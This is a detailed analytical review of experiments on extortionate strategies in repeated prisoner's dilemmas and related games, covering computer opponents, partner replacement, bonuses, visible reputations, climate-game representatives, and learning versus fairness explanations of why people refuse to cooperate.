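Wang and colleagues attribute the effect of length mainly to learning, since players can't learn much about a partly random rule in a few rounds. Xu and colleagues point out that players have to connect each round's score with their own choice in the round before to see that cooperating raises their later scores. Defecting earns more in the current round, whatever happened in the previous one. But a player who cooperated in the previous round can expect at least 1.61 points even by cooperating again, while one who defected can expect at most 1 point.

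However, learning cannot fully explain the effect of a game's length. Wang and colleagues found that scores and cooperation rates already differed between the long and short games during the first 60 rounds, when both groups had had the same amount of practice. They suggest that the prospect of a long future may have influenced people. Xu and colleagues told their students that the game would last more than 500 rounds. Trying out cooperation lowers a person's score a little at first, but what they learn is more useful if hundreds of rounds remain. A long game therefore gives people both more experience and a better reason to experiment, and the design does not separate the two.

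### What "a fixed computer program" tells people

The aware condition has a similar but more consequential problem. Students who are told that their opponent is a fixed computer program learn both that it is not a person and that it will not change its rule. Either fact could make them more willing to cooperate with an extortioner.

Wang and colleagues emphasise that the opponent is a machine. They argue that people are less likely to demand fairness and reciprocity from a machine, and so are freer to pursue their own earnings. A student who would resent another student for taking three quarters of the gains may not mind a program doing so, since a program cannot enjoy the money or suffer from losing it.

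The fixed rule gives people a different reason to stop resisting, because holding out for better terms makes sense only against an extortioner who can change strategy. Students who knew the program was fixed could not hope to teach it to cooperate more, as those who thought they were playing a person reasonably could. They therefore had less reason to refuse the terms, even if they disliked them just as much. Knowing there was a fixed rule may also have encouraged students to look for it, especially with pen and paper in front of them.

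Wang and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They leave open whether people would respond to a human who stuck to one strategy as they respond to a computer, and whether people would find the profitable reply sooner if they knew that the strategy was fixed. Their unaware condition does not help answer this, because "a fixed opponent" could mean an opponent who never changes strategy or the same opponent in every round. The experiment had neither a human opponent bound to a fixed rule nor a program that participants believed could adapt, so it could not separate the effect of knowing that the opponent is a program from the effect of knowing that its strategy is fixed.

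There is some evidence that what people can see of an extortioner's behaviour matters even when both sides are human. In a related game, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that extortioners beat the mutual cooperation payoff only when the other side could see how often the extortioner had cooperated before.

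People who know they face a program also don't always make the choices that earn them the most money. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against a robot that cooperated until they defected once and then defected for good. The participants knew this rule, which is far simpler than the extortionate one. Only 1–3% of them behaved exactly as rational choice theory predicts, and only 3–8% did so at least 95% of the time. If people so often depart from the most profitable play against a simple robot whose rule they know, some of the defections in the long game where participants knew they faced a program were probably mistakes rather than refusals to give in.

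How far the result extends depends on why people gave in once they knew they faced a program. Wang and colleagues suggest that firms might build ZD strategies into artificial intelligence products, such as Siri and self-driving cars, to maximise their profits. If people gave in because they do not expect fairness from machines, they might give in to these products too. If they gave in because the program could not change, the result applies only to products that people believe are fixed, and they might still hold out against one they thought would learn from their refusal.

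## The view that power and prizes decide whether extortion pays

Unlike the programs used in the experiments by Hilbe and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, people can give up extortion when it earns little, and they can make refusal more expensive. In four experiments with humans on both sides, extortion was rare or unprofitable under ordinary conditions. It paid when the exploiting side had another advantage: the power to replace a partner, a cash prize for finishing ahead, a visible record of past cooperation, or a game in which refusal could cost everyone nearly all their money.

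### Replacing a partner who refuses

In 2014, a year after the experiment with programs, Hilbe and colleagues let some players choose whom they played with. The 167 participants were again first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg, and they played 60 rounds for the same payoffs. In each group, one randomly chosen student was the "double player" and played a separate prisoner's dilemma with each of two "single players". Everyone saw all the moves after each round.

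Seventeen groups played only this game. The other 29 had a third single player, who started out inactive and earned nothing. After every ten rounds, the double player could swap one of the two active partners for the inactive one.

Double players used this power mainly against less cooperative single players. Single players who had cooperated half the time or less lost their place in 51% of cases, compared with 17% for those who had cooperated more. Single players' cooperation rose from 43.5% in the first 20 rounds to 64.4% in the last 20, partly because double players removed the least cooperative people. Individuals also became more cooperative, going from 43.6% in their first ten active rounds to 56.9% in their last ten.

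Hilbe and colleagues counted double players as extortioners if they cooperated at least 10% less than the single players did and if their group's least cooperative single player earned less than its most cooperative one, which suggests that cooperating increased earnings. Thirteen of the 29 double players who could replace partners met both conditions, compared with one of the 17 who could not.

| Groups with replacement | 13 extortioners | 16 other double players |
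|---|---|---|
| Double player's earnings per interaction | €0.271 | €0.221 |
| Partners' earnings per interaction | €0.161 | €0.221 |
| Double player's cooperation rate | 37.1% | 51.9% |
| Partners' cooperation rate | 59.2% | 51.9% |

The extortioners' surplus was 2.8 times their partners', close to the ratio of the strong extortion program, but those partners cooperated about twice as often as the students who had faced that program.

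The threat of replacement explains extortion's success better than the strategy does. In an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee at least the mutual-defection payoff by defecting in every round. Replacement removes that guarantee, because a replaced player becomes inactive and earns nothing. Hilbe and colleagues show that play can then settle into a pattern where the double player defects in almost every round while both partners always cooperate. Without replacement, the partners would do better to defect.

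Being able to replace a partner also protects the extortioner. The strong extortion program had no defence against a person who withheld cooperation, but a double player has to tolerate this only until the next chance to replace that person.

Extortioners' play within each block of ten rounds fits this account. Extortioners cooperated in 43.8% of the first five rounds but only 30.4% of the last five, just before they decided whom to keep. Their partners' cooperation did not fall significantly, perhaps because looking uncooperative was riskiest then.

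Only a few single players tried to oppose an extortioner, and those who did usually lost their places soon. The least cooperative partner of an extortioner was active for 30 rounds on average and earned €4.59 in total, compared with 35.3 rounds and €7.53 for the least cooperative partner of a double player who did not extort. The questionnaires suggest that many players who lost their places had come to regret their early moves by the end.

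The count of 13 may overstate how many people set out to extort. About three quarters of double players met the second condition whether or not they could replace anyone (22 of 29 and 13 of 17), so it did little to separate extortioners from the rest. Fifteen of the 29 met the first condition, so about 11 would have met both by chance if the two conditions were unrelated.

The extortioners' 5-cent advantage is also hard to interpret as the reward for extorting. A double player who tried to exploit partners but met firm resistance would have ended up in mutual defection. Both sides would then have cooperated about equally rarely, so the player would have counted as a non-extortioner. The table therefore compares successful extortion with a mixture of fair play and failed extortion.

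Comparing the two versions of the game avoids this problem because it does not depend on who counts as an extortioner. Double players earned significantly more per interaction when they could replace partners (24.3 cents) than when they could not (20.7 cents). Active single players earned about the same in both versions (19.4 and 18.8 cents), but three people shared two places, so each sat out a third of the rounds on average.

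Even the successful extortioners averaged less than the 30 cents that steady mutual cooperation pays. Some double players earned more than that, up to 34.3 cents, but only in the groups with replacement. An extortioner and a partner together earned 43.2 cents per interaction, about the same as the 44.2 cents other pairs earned, so extortion here mostly moved money from the partner to the extortioner.

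### A prize for finishing ahead

Becks and Milinski gave both players equal power and varied who could win a bonus. In November 2016, 51 pairs of biology students in Kiel played a repeated prisoner's dilemma for 49 rounds with the usual payoffs. Fifteen pairs had no bonus. In 18 pairs, one randomly chosen player would win an extra €10 by earning at least 10% more than the partner, and both players knew which one had been chosen. In the other 18, either player could win the €10 in the same way.

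Players in the bonus games earned about €9.30 each from the 49 rounds, so the €10 prize would more than double an average player's earnings. The lead needed to win it was small. At those earnings, a player could get 10% ahead by defecting against a cooperator two more times than the partner did.

| | No bonus | Bonus for one named player | Bonus open to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rate | 54.8% | 35% | 35% |
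| Earnings per round | €0.231 | €0.189 | €0.190 |
| Rounds in which both defected | 24% | 46% | 45% |

Ten of the 18 named players won their bonus. Only two of their 18 partners, who had no bonus to win, finished ahead by the same margin. In the two bonus games, Becks and Milinski identified 19 players whose play resembled extortion, and eight of these were named players. In the game without a bonus, they found no extortioners but identified nine players who met their criteria for generosity.

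Their rule counted a player as extortion-like if the player earned at least 10% more than the partner, and the partner did not earn less in the ten-round block in which the partner cooperated most. The second condition excludes plain defectors, whose partners lose by cooperating. But because the first condition requires extortioners to finish ahead, the finding that they out-earned their partners follows from how they were selected.

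Finishing ahead is a poor sign of extortion. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2019) analyses a computer tournament of 204 strategies. A program that always defected beat its opponent in 93% of its matches, compared with 85% to 87% for three true extortionate programs.

Becks and Milinski acknowledge that the play they found did not strictly meet Press and Dyson's definition of extortion. In the game where both players could win, some of the supposed extortioners earned less than their partners when cooperation was low, which a strict extortioner never does in the long run. Becks and Milinski suggest that generosity and extortion form a spectrum, and that a prize outside the game changes where people fall on it.

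They also conclude that extortion paid only because of the bonus, and that these players would have earned more from the game itself by being generous. The first claim is well supported, since earnings from the game fell by nearly a fifth when there was a bonus to win. The second is less certain, because the statistical test compares the 19 extortion-like players with the partners of the nine generous players, and the selection ensured that those partners had earned more than the generous players.

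The partners resisted a good deal, although Becks and Milinski say the extortioners forced them to give in. In the game with a named player, partners across all 18 pairs defected in 62% of rounds, and both players defected in almost half. People who faced the mild extortion program had defected about as often as these partners.

The extortion-like players did not become more cooperative in response. In the named-player game, all but one of them returned their partner's cooperation less often in the last 19 rounds than in the first 30. In the game where either player could win, this rate did not change significantly.

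The way the bonus was awarded helps explain why the extortioners held firm. Refusing to cooperate normally puts pressure on an extortioner by reducing their total earnings, but this bonus depended on their lead over their partner. If a partner who has fallen behind defects for the rest of the game, most of that lead remains, because mutual defection pays both players the same. To take the bonus away, the partner would have to defect while the extortioner cooperates, which is difficult against someone who mostly defects.

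A partner who refused throughout this experiment also risked losing a bonus. Becks and Milinski offered each player a further €5 if the pair averaged more than €0.30 a round, to keep pairs from getting stuck in mutual defection. Without this bonus, people might have resisted extortion more.

After the game, the students rated how much they would like to play with the same partner again, from 1 for "very much" to 7 for "not at all". Named players who had extorted received an average rating of 5.1 from their partners and gave them 2.8. In pairs where both players could win the bonus, the extortion-like players received 3.5 and their partners 3.8, close to the middle of the scale. People may mind being exploited less when they had the same opportunity, although each average comes from only about ten pairs.

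### A record that the other side can see

Extortion can be profitable without a bonus, even between people who have no power to replace each other. A visible record of past cooperation was enough in an experiment by D'Arcangelo and colleagues, in which 112 students at the University of Trento played a simultaneous trust game.

One player is the truster and the other is the trustee. A truster who defects gets the mutual-defection payoff whatever the trustee does. A truster who cooperates gets more than that if the trustee also cooperates, and less if the trustee defects. The trustee earns the most by defecting when the truster cooperates, so only the trustee can earn more than the mutual-cooperation payoff.

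With the payoffs in this experiment, a truster gains by cooperating with any trustee who cooperates more than a quarter of the time. A trustee can therefore extort with a very simple rule, such as cooperating at random in half the rounds. The truster's best response is to always cooperate, and the trustee then earns more than under mutual cooperation.

It is hard to get trusters to put up with the defections. Suppose that trusters see only a trustee's last move. After a defection, they can't tell a trustee who cooperates three quarters of the time from one who never cooperates. If trusters forgive defections, the trustee does best to defect every time, and trusters would then do better to stop forgiving. If they punish defections, the trustee loses by each one and might as well always cooperate. So no stable arrangement lets the trustee defect some of the time and earn more than mutual cooperation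 pays.

Such an arrangement is possible when trusters can see how often a trustee has cooperated. They can cooperate with anyone whose record is above some level and refuse everyone below it. The trustee can then defect in a fixed share of rounds without losing their cooperation, but will lose it by defecting more often. Being observed usually restrains people who exploit others, and it does so here, but it also lets the trustee build a reputation for being just cooperative enough.

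Each trustee played at least 20 rounds, each with a randomly chosen truster. Some trusters saw how often the trustee had cooperated in all previous rounds, and others saw only the trustee's last move. In a second part of the experiment, the students submitted rules that a computer followed to play for them.

| | Frequency visible (29 trustees) | Only last move visible (27 trustees) |
|---|---|---|
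| Earned more than mutual cooperation, round-by-round play | 34% | None |
| Earned more than mutual cooperation, submitted rules | 59% | None |
| Tried an extortionate cooperation rate, round-by-round play | 86% | 63% |
| Tried an extortionate cooperation rate, submitted rules | 72% | 48% |

Many trustees tried to take more than an equal share even where, in theory, they could not succeed. They failed because most trusters who saw only the last move played something like tit for tat, answering defection with defection.

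When trusters could see how often a trustee had cooperated, none insisted on full cooperation. The most common rule was to cooperate with anyone who had cooperated at least half the time. Given the payoff relations that D'Arcangelo and colleagues report, a trustee who cooperates exactly half the time leaves the truster only 20% of the combined surplus, less than the 25% that the strong extortion program leaves a person who gives in. Some trusters (28% in round-by-round play and 17% with submitted rules) would cooperate with someone who had cooperated only a quarter of the time, which left them no surplus.

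Trustees generally asked for less than they could have got. The rule they submitted most often was to cooperate 75% of the time, which leaves the truster about 36% of the surplus.

D'Arcangelo and colleagues conclude that fairness matters considerably less in this game than in the ultimatum game. The rules may explain some of the difference. Trusters met a different trustee each round, so a truster who refused bad terms alone lost earnings by refusing, while any resulting improvement in terms mostly benefited other trusters. Defecting against a trustee with an acceptable record also brings no immediate gain, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma. Trusters who disliked unfairness as much as ultimatum-game responders do might therefore still have cooperated.

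### A game in which refusal can cost everything

In a collective-risk game, which models negotiations over climate change, people who refuse to make up for others' selfishness can lose nearly all their money. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which 630 students from five German universities played such a game. Each player starts with €40 and puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account reaches half of the players' combined starting money, they all keep what they have left. If it falls short, they have a 90% chance of losing all of it.

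Fifteen groups had six players and 15 had 18 players. Another 15 groups of 18 were split into six "countries" of three, each with a representative who contributed on behalf of all three. Every group played the game three times. The first representatives were chosen at random, and the countries could re-elect or replace them before the second and third games.

Milinski and colleagues called players selfish if they contributed less than the fair share of €20. Selfish players were more common among the representatives than in the groups of six. The representatives whom voters re-elected after the first game had contributed less than those they voted out, but this was not true after the second game. Of the 42 selfish representatives who won re-election, 34 were selfish again in the next game.

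Voters were only part of the cause, because the representatives already contributed less than the players in groups of six in the first game, before any election. Only 33% of the representatives' groups reached the target in that game, compared with 60% of the groups of six. İriş, Lee and Tavoni (2019) found a similar effect in *Delegation and public pressure in a threshold public goods game*. Their elected delegates contributed less when teammates could recommend an amount, because the delegates gave more weight to the lower of the two recommendations.

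Elections do not always favour selfish candidates, however. In Hamman, Weber and Woon (2011), *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods*, groups elected prosocial leaders, replaced those who did not bring about full contributions, and provided the public good in full. The results may differ because these leaders answered to the group that shared the benefit, while the representatives in the climate game answered to three people who gained if the other countries paid more.

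Milinski and colleagues then identified the selfish players as extortioners by three marks: they contributed less than the others, got the others to make up the difference, and did so consistently. Fair players made up the deficit in 73 of the 135 games, or 54%. The share of groups that reached the target rose from 40% in the first game to 56% in the second and 67% in the third.

These results are the same evidence, because a group reaches its target exactly when the fair players' extra contributions cover what the selfish players held back. The three percentages come from the same 73 games, divided into 18, 25 and 30. A better sign that people gave in is that the fair players' contributions rose significantly over the three games while the selfish players' did not. How often they gave in also varied by type of group. In the third game, the fair players covered the deficit in 13 of the 15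 groups of six, 10 of the 15 groups with representatives, and only 7 of the 15 groups in which 18 people decided for themselves.

It is more doubtful whether the selfish players extorted anyone in Press and Dyson's sense. In the paper's mathematical model, an extortioner contributes a fixed fraction of the others' average contribution in the previous round. But the experiment did not test for that pattern, and the game gives people a reason to compensate even for a player who ignores what they contribute.

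If one member of a group of six contributes nothing, the other five can still reach the target by giving €24 each, which leaves them €16 each. If they also contribute nothing, they can expect to keep only €4 each. Simple free riding therefore meets all three marks whenever the rest of the group would rather pay extra than take the risk.

Refusal also costs much more in the climate game than in a prisoner's dilemma. A person who always defects against the strong extortion program gives up about €5.50 over 60 rounds compared with cooperating fully. In the climate game, a player with €20 left in the last round who can close a €4 gap keeps €16 by paying and can expect to keep €2 by refusing. Milinski and colleagues speculate that these higher stakes made people more tolerant of extortion. That is plausible given these amounts, but the experiment did not vary the stakes.

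### Are 40% of people potential extortioners?

Milinski writes in his review that the experiments on replacement, bonuses and elected representatives found about 40% of participants to be potential extortioners. He infers that about 40% of people in the real world might be extortioners "disguised as nice folks". In the abstract, he claims only that about 40% of people choose extortion in competitive situations or when they have the power to replace others.

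Only the narrower claim is close to the results. The shares were near 40% in two of the conditions and very different in others.

| Situation | Players whose play met the test for extortion |
|---|---|
| Double player who cannot replace partners | 1 of 17 (6%) |
| Double player who can replace partners | 13 of 29 (45%) |
| Equal players, no bonus | None found among 30 |
| Player with a bonus for finishing ahead | 8 of 18 (44%) |
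| Equal players, bonus open to both | 11 of 36 (31%) |
| Trustee with a visible record, round-by-round play | 86% of 29 |

The trust game, which is not among the experiments Milinski relied on, had a much looser test, since a trustee who cooperated in 95% of rounds counted as extortionate. The share of players counted as extortionate therefore depends on the definition, but the rest of the table shows how much it also depends on the situation. Double players were chosen at random, so there is no reason to think that the 29 who could replace partners were greedier than the 17 who could not.

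Milinski supports the estimate with an evolutionary argument. Because extortioners gain nothing from each other, they do worse as they become more common, and beyond some limit generous players do better and spread. He infers that limit from the 40% in the experiments.

The experiments could not have revealed such a limit. A population reaches it only if successful strategies spread over time and extortioners often meet each other. The participants played in fixed groups or pairs, and a double player never faced another double player, so nothing in the design would have moved the share of extortioners toward the limit.

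The estimate also assumes that an observer can recognise an extortioner from a few dozen rounds. In an example from Knight and colleagues, a program with a known extortionate rule played 20 rounds against an opponent that alternated between cooperating and defecting. The rule was to cooperate with probabilities 8/9, 1/2, 1/3 and 0 after CC, CD, DC and DD. Its actual frequencies of cooperation were 2/2, 1/5, 3/8 and 0/4, which do not fit the definition of a ZD strategy. Games of 49 or 60 rounds give somewhat better estimates, but Knight and colleagues used 2,000 rounds per match and repeated each match 60 times. Researchers who study people have to use looser tests, which also count people as extortioners who were not following an extortionate rule.

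Extortion also need not be a fixed trait. The highest-scoring programs in Knight and colleagues' tournament behaved extortionately towards weak opponents and cooperated with strong ones. A person who did the same would count as an extortioner or a fair player depending on the partner.

Experiments with ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemmas provide little evidence of a large hidden group of extortioners. *Direct reciprocity among humans* (Rossetti and Hilbe, 2023) reviews experiments in which pairs play without a known last round. The most common strategies seem to be tit for tat and its variants, constant defection, and cooperating until the other player defects once. However, researchers often infer these strategies by finding which rule on a prepared list best fits a person's moves, and this method cannot detect extortioners if extortion is not on the list.

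The 40% figure is imprecise even as an estimate for people who can replace their partners. Only 29 people were double players, and 13 of them were extortioners, so the true share for similar students could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 62%.

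## Is refusal a punishment or a failure to learn?

A person who withholds cooperation from an extortioner may be giving up money to oppose an unfair split, or may never have found out that cooperating pays. Much of the data fits both explanations. A simple model of learning from rewards reproduces most of the German result without assuming that people care about fairness. The model fits less well with the long game in which Wang and colleagues told people about the program, unless that knowledge changed how people began to play.

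### A learner who repeats what paid

Spanknebel and Pawelzik modelled a person who becomes likelier to repeat a move the more it has just earned. In the simplest version, the person cooperates with some probability p, which changes after every round:

after cooperating: new p = old p + ε × payoff

after defecting: new p = old p − ε × payoff

The learning rate ε sets how much one payoff changes p, which always stays between 0 and 1. This learner ignores what the other player earns and attributes each payoff entirely to the move made in the same round.

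A learner who credits each payoff to the move just made misjudges cooperation against an extortioner, because the benefit of cooperating arrives a round later. If the learner cooperates, then defects in the next round and earns 5 points, they credit the points to the defection, although the earlier cooperation made them possible.

The table shows what a person earns against the strong extortion program by cooperating at random in a fixed share of rounds.

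| Share of rounds in which the person cooperates | Average points in rounds of cooperation | Average points in rounds of defection | Average over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.42 | 1.56 | 1.28 |
| 50% | 0.87 | 2.17 | 1.52 |
| 75% | 1.37 | 2.83 | 1.73 |
| 100% | 1.91 | – | 1.91 |

Overall earnings, shown in the last column, rise with cooperation, so a person who compared whole strategies would learn to cooperate. But in every row where the person sometimes defects, they earn more points in the rounds when they defect than in the rounds when they cooperate. A person who cooperates half the time gets 0.87 points on average for cooperating and 2.17 for defecting. The learning rule therefore pushes this person towards defection, which lowers their overall earnings.

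### Tipping points

The rule does not always lead to defection, because a move can gain strength only when the person makes it. Someone who cooperates in most rounds gets many small pushes towards cooperation and a few large ones towards defection. Spanknebel and Pawelzik calculate that the two balance at a cooperation rate of about 0.69 against strong extortion. At that rate, the person cooperates more than twice as often as they defect, but earns less than half as much from a round of cooperation as from a round of defection.

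The balance is unstable. A person who starts above it tends to drift up to full cooperation, and one who starts below it tends to drift down to none. Two people who start with nearly the same habits can therefore end up behaving in opposite ways, even though they learn by the same rule and face the same program.

This simplest learning model cannot explain the German experiment. The tipping point for the strong generous program is 0.65, almost the same as for extortion, and most of the students began well below both. The model therefore predicts that most of them would drift towards defection whichever program they faced.

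Spanknebel and Pawelzik therefore gave the learner a little memory. The second version has one probability of cooperating after the program has cooperated and another after it has defected, and each payoff changes only the one the person has just used. What decides the outcome now depends on the program:

- **Strong generosity:** The chance of cooperating after a cooperative move matters most. People who start above roughly 0.4 drift towards always returning cooperation. The generous program never breaks off mutual cooperation, so both sides then cooperate for good.
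- **Strong extortion:** The chance of cooperating after a defection matters most. People who start below roughly 0.45 drift towards never cooperating after a defection. The extortionate program never cooperates after mutual defection either, so both sides then defect for good.

An ordinary conditional cooperator, who usually returns cooperation and seldom forgives a defection, is on the cooperative side of the first threshold but not the second. Even if such a person cared only about money, they would learn to cooperate with the generous program and defect against the extortionate one.

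This result depends largely on the model's assumptions about how people start. Spanknebel and Pawelzik drew each simulated person's chance of cooperating after a cooperative move from between 0.45 and 1, and the chance after a defection from between 0 and 0.45. Those ranges put nearly everyone on the cooperative side with generosity and on the defecting side with extortion before any learning. The ranges are plausible, since the German students cooperated 81% of the time after a cooperative move and 22% after a defection. But those percentages are averages over the whole game, so they include the effects of whatever the students learned while playing.

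The simulated people also learned three times as fast from cooperating as from defecting. Spanknebel and Pawelzik say that the model can explain the difference between the programs without this bias, but that the bias improves the predictions for individuals. They also acknowledge that the bias is equivalent to assuming that people place an extra value on mutual cooperation, so the version that fits best is not purely about money.

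### How well the learning model fits

Spanknebel and Pawelzik compared 10,201 simulated players with the students in the German experiment. Against generosity, the simulated players' cooperation rate rose from 47% to 76%, and the students also reached about 76% in the last ten rounds. The model also reproduced the wide variation between individual students. Against strong extortion, about the same share of simulated players and students never cooperated in the last ten rounds. Against strong generosity, the largest group of both simulated players and students always cooperated, though this group made up a smaller share of the simulated players.

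The model is less accurate about how cooperation with extortioners changes over time. Simulated cooperation fell from 47% to 24%, while the students' cooperation, if anything, rose slightly. Spanknebel and Pawelzik are too generous when they describe the simulation as fully consistent with the data. The model correctly predicts that people will not learn to cooperate with an extortioner, but it also predicts that they will learn to defect more, which the students did not do.

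A more demanding test used each student's choices in the first ten rounds to predict how often that student would cooperate in the last ten. If the predictions were perfect, the line relating actual to predicted cooperation would have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. The actual line had a slope of 0.69 and an intercept of 0.26, so students with a predicted cooperation rate of zero cooperated about a quarter of the time on average.

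This is a respectable result for a model that its designers had not tuned closely to the data. However, early behaviour would also predict later behaviour if people differed in how much they minded unequal earnings. A student who strongly disliked falling behind would cooperate little both at the start and at the end.

The 500-round games also test the model, which predicts that most people will end up either always or never cooperating. Xu and colleagues report how much cooperation rates varied in the last hundred rounds among people who knew they were playing a program. The last column of the table shows what the standard deviation would be if everyone had ended up either always or never cooperating.

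| Last 100 rounds, aware | Average cooperation rate | Standard deviation between people | Standard deviation if everyone always or never cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion | 75.7% | 22 points | 43 points |
| Generosity | 71.6% | 39 points | 45 points |

The people facing a generous program had nearly split into two camps, as the model predicts. Those facing an extortionate one had not, and many must still have been cooperating in some rounds and defecting in others. The model's one other resting point, at which a person always does the opposite of what the program just did, does not explain their behavior, because they cooperated more often after the program had cooperated than after it had defected.

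### A learner who also cares about fairness

McAvoy and colleagues took a different approach to the German data, comparing a selfish learner with one who follows a rule they call fairness-mediated team learning. Both learners repeatedly consider a small change to their current strategy and decide whether to adopt it. The selfish learner adopts the change if it would raise their own payoff.

The fair-minded learner has two aims and chooses between them at random each time. One is efficiency, which means switching only if the two players' combined payoff would rise. The other is fairness, which means switching only if the gap between their payoffs would shrink. The probability of choosing efficiency is:

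ω = exp(−(payoff gap)² / 2σ²)

Here σ (sigma) measures how much inequality the learner tolerates. With no gap, the learner considers only efficiency. Efficiency gets 61% of the weight when the gap equals σ, and 14% when the gap is twice σ.

Full cooperation with a generous program both maximizes the combined payoff and makes payoffs equal, but with an extortioner these aims conflict. Starting from mutual defection, where payoffs are equal, the learner tries cooperating because this raises the combined payoff. The extortioner then earns more than the learner, who cooperates less because the payoffs are unequal. The rule therefore leads to partial refusal, as seen in 16 of the 30 students facing extortion in the last ten rounds of the German experiment.

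McAvoy and colleagues simulated each type of learner against the two strong programs. The learners began by cooperating at random 35% of the time and had 100 chances to revise their strategies. The selfish learner came to cooperate equally with both programs, while the fair-minded learner cooperated fully only with the generous program.

The students behaved like the fair-minded learner. Their cooperation rate began at 31.3% against both programs. By the last three rounds it had reached 85.4% against strong generosity, but only 33.3% against strong extortion. McAvoy and colleagues conclude that selfish learning cannot explain how people behave when fairness and earnings conflict.

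### What the selfish learner would have to know

The reanalysis rules out only a very capable kind of selfish learner. In the simulations, this learner compares what two whole strategies would earn against the program over a game that lasts 1,000 rounds on average, and always identifies the better one. Those long-run payoffs already include the delayed benefit of cooperating, so the learner cannot credit it to the wrong move.

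A student in the laboratory has no such information. Suppose a student facing strong extortion cooperated at random in 30% of the first 30 rounds and in 40% of the next 30. This would raise the student's expected earnings by about 0.1 points a round. But payoffs in a single round range from 0 to 5 points, so chance would often hide a gain this small. The student would earn more in the second half of the game than in the first only about six times in ten.

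McAvoy and colleagues acknowledge that a learner who doesn't know the opponent's strategy must still be able to judge reliably whether a change would be an improvement. But sixty rounds against a partly random program give a person little chance to do this.

They also write that their predictions hold whatever the exact form of the learning rule. That is true of learners who can tell which strategy earns more in the long run, but the short-sighted learner with memory, who is just as selfish, ends up cooperating with one program and defecting against the other. The students' behaviour therefore counts against far-sighted selfishness but does not rule out the short-sighted kind.

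Hilbe and colleagues doubted that people had failed to learn, because people did learn to cooperate with the generous programs, which were equally complex. But the generous programs give much clearer feedback. Cooperation is the best reply to both the strong generous program and the strong extortion program. A person who cooperates steadily soon earns 3 points in every round with the generous program, but earns nothing in 36% of rounds with the extortion program, however long the game lasts.

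The results for the mild programs do not settle the matter either. People's cooperation differed less between mild extortion and mild generosity than between the strong versions, which McAvoy and colleagues attribute to the weaker conflict between fairness and earnings. But the simplest short-sighted learner's tipping points are also closer together with the mild programs (about 0.66 and 0.65) than with the strong ones, so the learning explanation predicts a smaller difference too.

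### What the cost of refusing can show

Hilbe and colleagues described refusal as a form of costly punishment that lowered the strong extortion program's payoff by about 2.6 times as much as the person's own. But the program's rule keeps this ratio near three whatever the person's motive, so the ratio is not evidence of what the person intended.

When a person refuses to cooperate with the strong generous program, the program also loses three points for each point the person loses. Nobody describes a student who defected against it as punishing generosity, even though that student did the same relative damage as one who defected against the extortioner.

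When a player refused to cooperate, the mild extortion program lost 1.5 times as much as the player did, so punishing it cost twice as much as doing the same damage to the strong program. If people were punishing, we might expect them to refuse the strong program more often, and they did. But they might have done so because punishing it was cheaper or because its split was more unequal, since the same number, χ, determines both. A short-sighted learner would also have refused the strong program more often, because it returned cooperation less reliably.

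### What people changed when they knew about the program

The effect of telling people that their opponent is a computer is better evidence that they refuse out of concern for fairness. A learner who responds only to payoffs has no reason to play differently after being told this. Yet in the 500-round games, people who knew cooperated more with the extortioner over time, while those who did not know gradually cooperated less.

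The unaware group also rules out the explanation that the German students merely needed more time to learn, since another 440 rounds should then have helped. Short-sighted learning remains a possible explanation, because more rounds of mutual defection only strengthen a short-sighted learner's habit of defecting.

The short-sighted learner can explain the aware group as well only if knowing about the program changed how people started playing. There is some evidence that it did. Wang and colleagues found that people who knew they faced a program were more likely to cooperate after it had defected, and in the learning model the outcome of a game with an extortioner depends on this probability. If the information raised its initial value from around 20% to above 50%, the model would predict that most people go on to cooperate fully.

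The published figures cover whole games, so they do not show whether people were more forgiving from the start or became so as they learned. But people played the long and short games differently in the first 60 rounds, which suggests that instructions can change early behaviour.

That would still leave open why people forgive a program more readily than a person. If they don't take offence at a machine, a social motive determines how they start playing, and ordinary learning explains what they do after that. If they treat a fixed program as a puzzle to solve, fairness plays no part. Punishment and failure to learn are therefore not strict alternatives. A student could begin by resenting defections and so never discover what cooperation was worth.

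The short game in which people knew they faced a computer, however, suggests a failure to learn. McAvoy and colleagues write that the difference in cooperation between the programs disappears when people know this, because fairness then no longer matters. But the difference disappeared only in the 500-round game. In the 60-round game, people who knew still cooperated significantly more with the generous program. If knowing removes concerns about fairness, something else caused this difference, most likely that the extortioner is harder to learn about.

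People also make mistakes when they know exactly what a program will do. In the experiment by Duffy and colleagues, once a participant defected, the robot defected in every later round, and participants knew this. Cooperating after defecting could therefore only lose them money, yet 40% to 54% of people in the three samples did it at least once. Many others cooperated for a while and then defected, apparently guessing that the game was about to end. Neither pattern is easy to explain as a protest against unfairness, since cooperating with this robot paid both sides equally. People who did better on a test of cognitive reflection cooperated less often after defecting, and they earned more.

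### Anger and ultimatums

An experiment that recorded people's feelings during the game gives some reason to doubt that anger drove the students' refusals, despite Milinski's recollection that they hated their opponents. Angelika-Nikita, de Melo and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Partner Expressions on Felt Emotion*, reanalysed 20-round games in which people recruited online faced the strong extortionate or strong generous program but believed they were playing another person. Each payoff was two points higher than usual, which leaves the extortioner's three-to-one ratio unchanged.

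The opponent also had an animated face. In one version, it showed joy after exploiting the participant and regret after mutual cooperation. In the other, its expressions suggested that it valued cooperation. After each round, participants reported how they felt about the outcome.

People's decisions depended strongly on the opponent's moves, but their feelings depended far more on its expressions than on its moves. People took more pleasure in cooperating with an opponent that looked cooperative, even if it was exploiting them. If people refused mainly out of anger at being exploited, the opponent's moves should have strongly affected their feelings as well as their decisions.

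This is only modest evidence against the punishment explanation. People have little time to recognise extortion in twenty rounds, and a person can refuse an unfair split on principle without feeling angry. The participants were also playing for tickets in a $30 lottery, so the inequality may not have seemed worth resenting.

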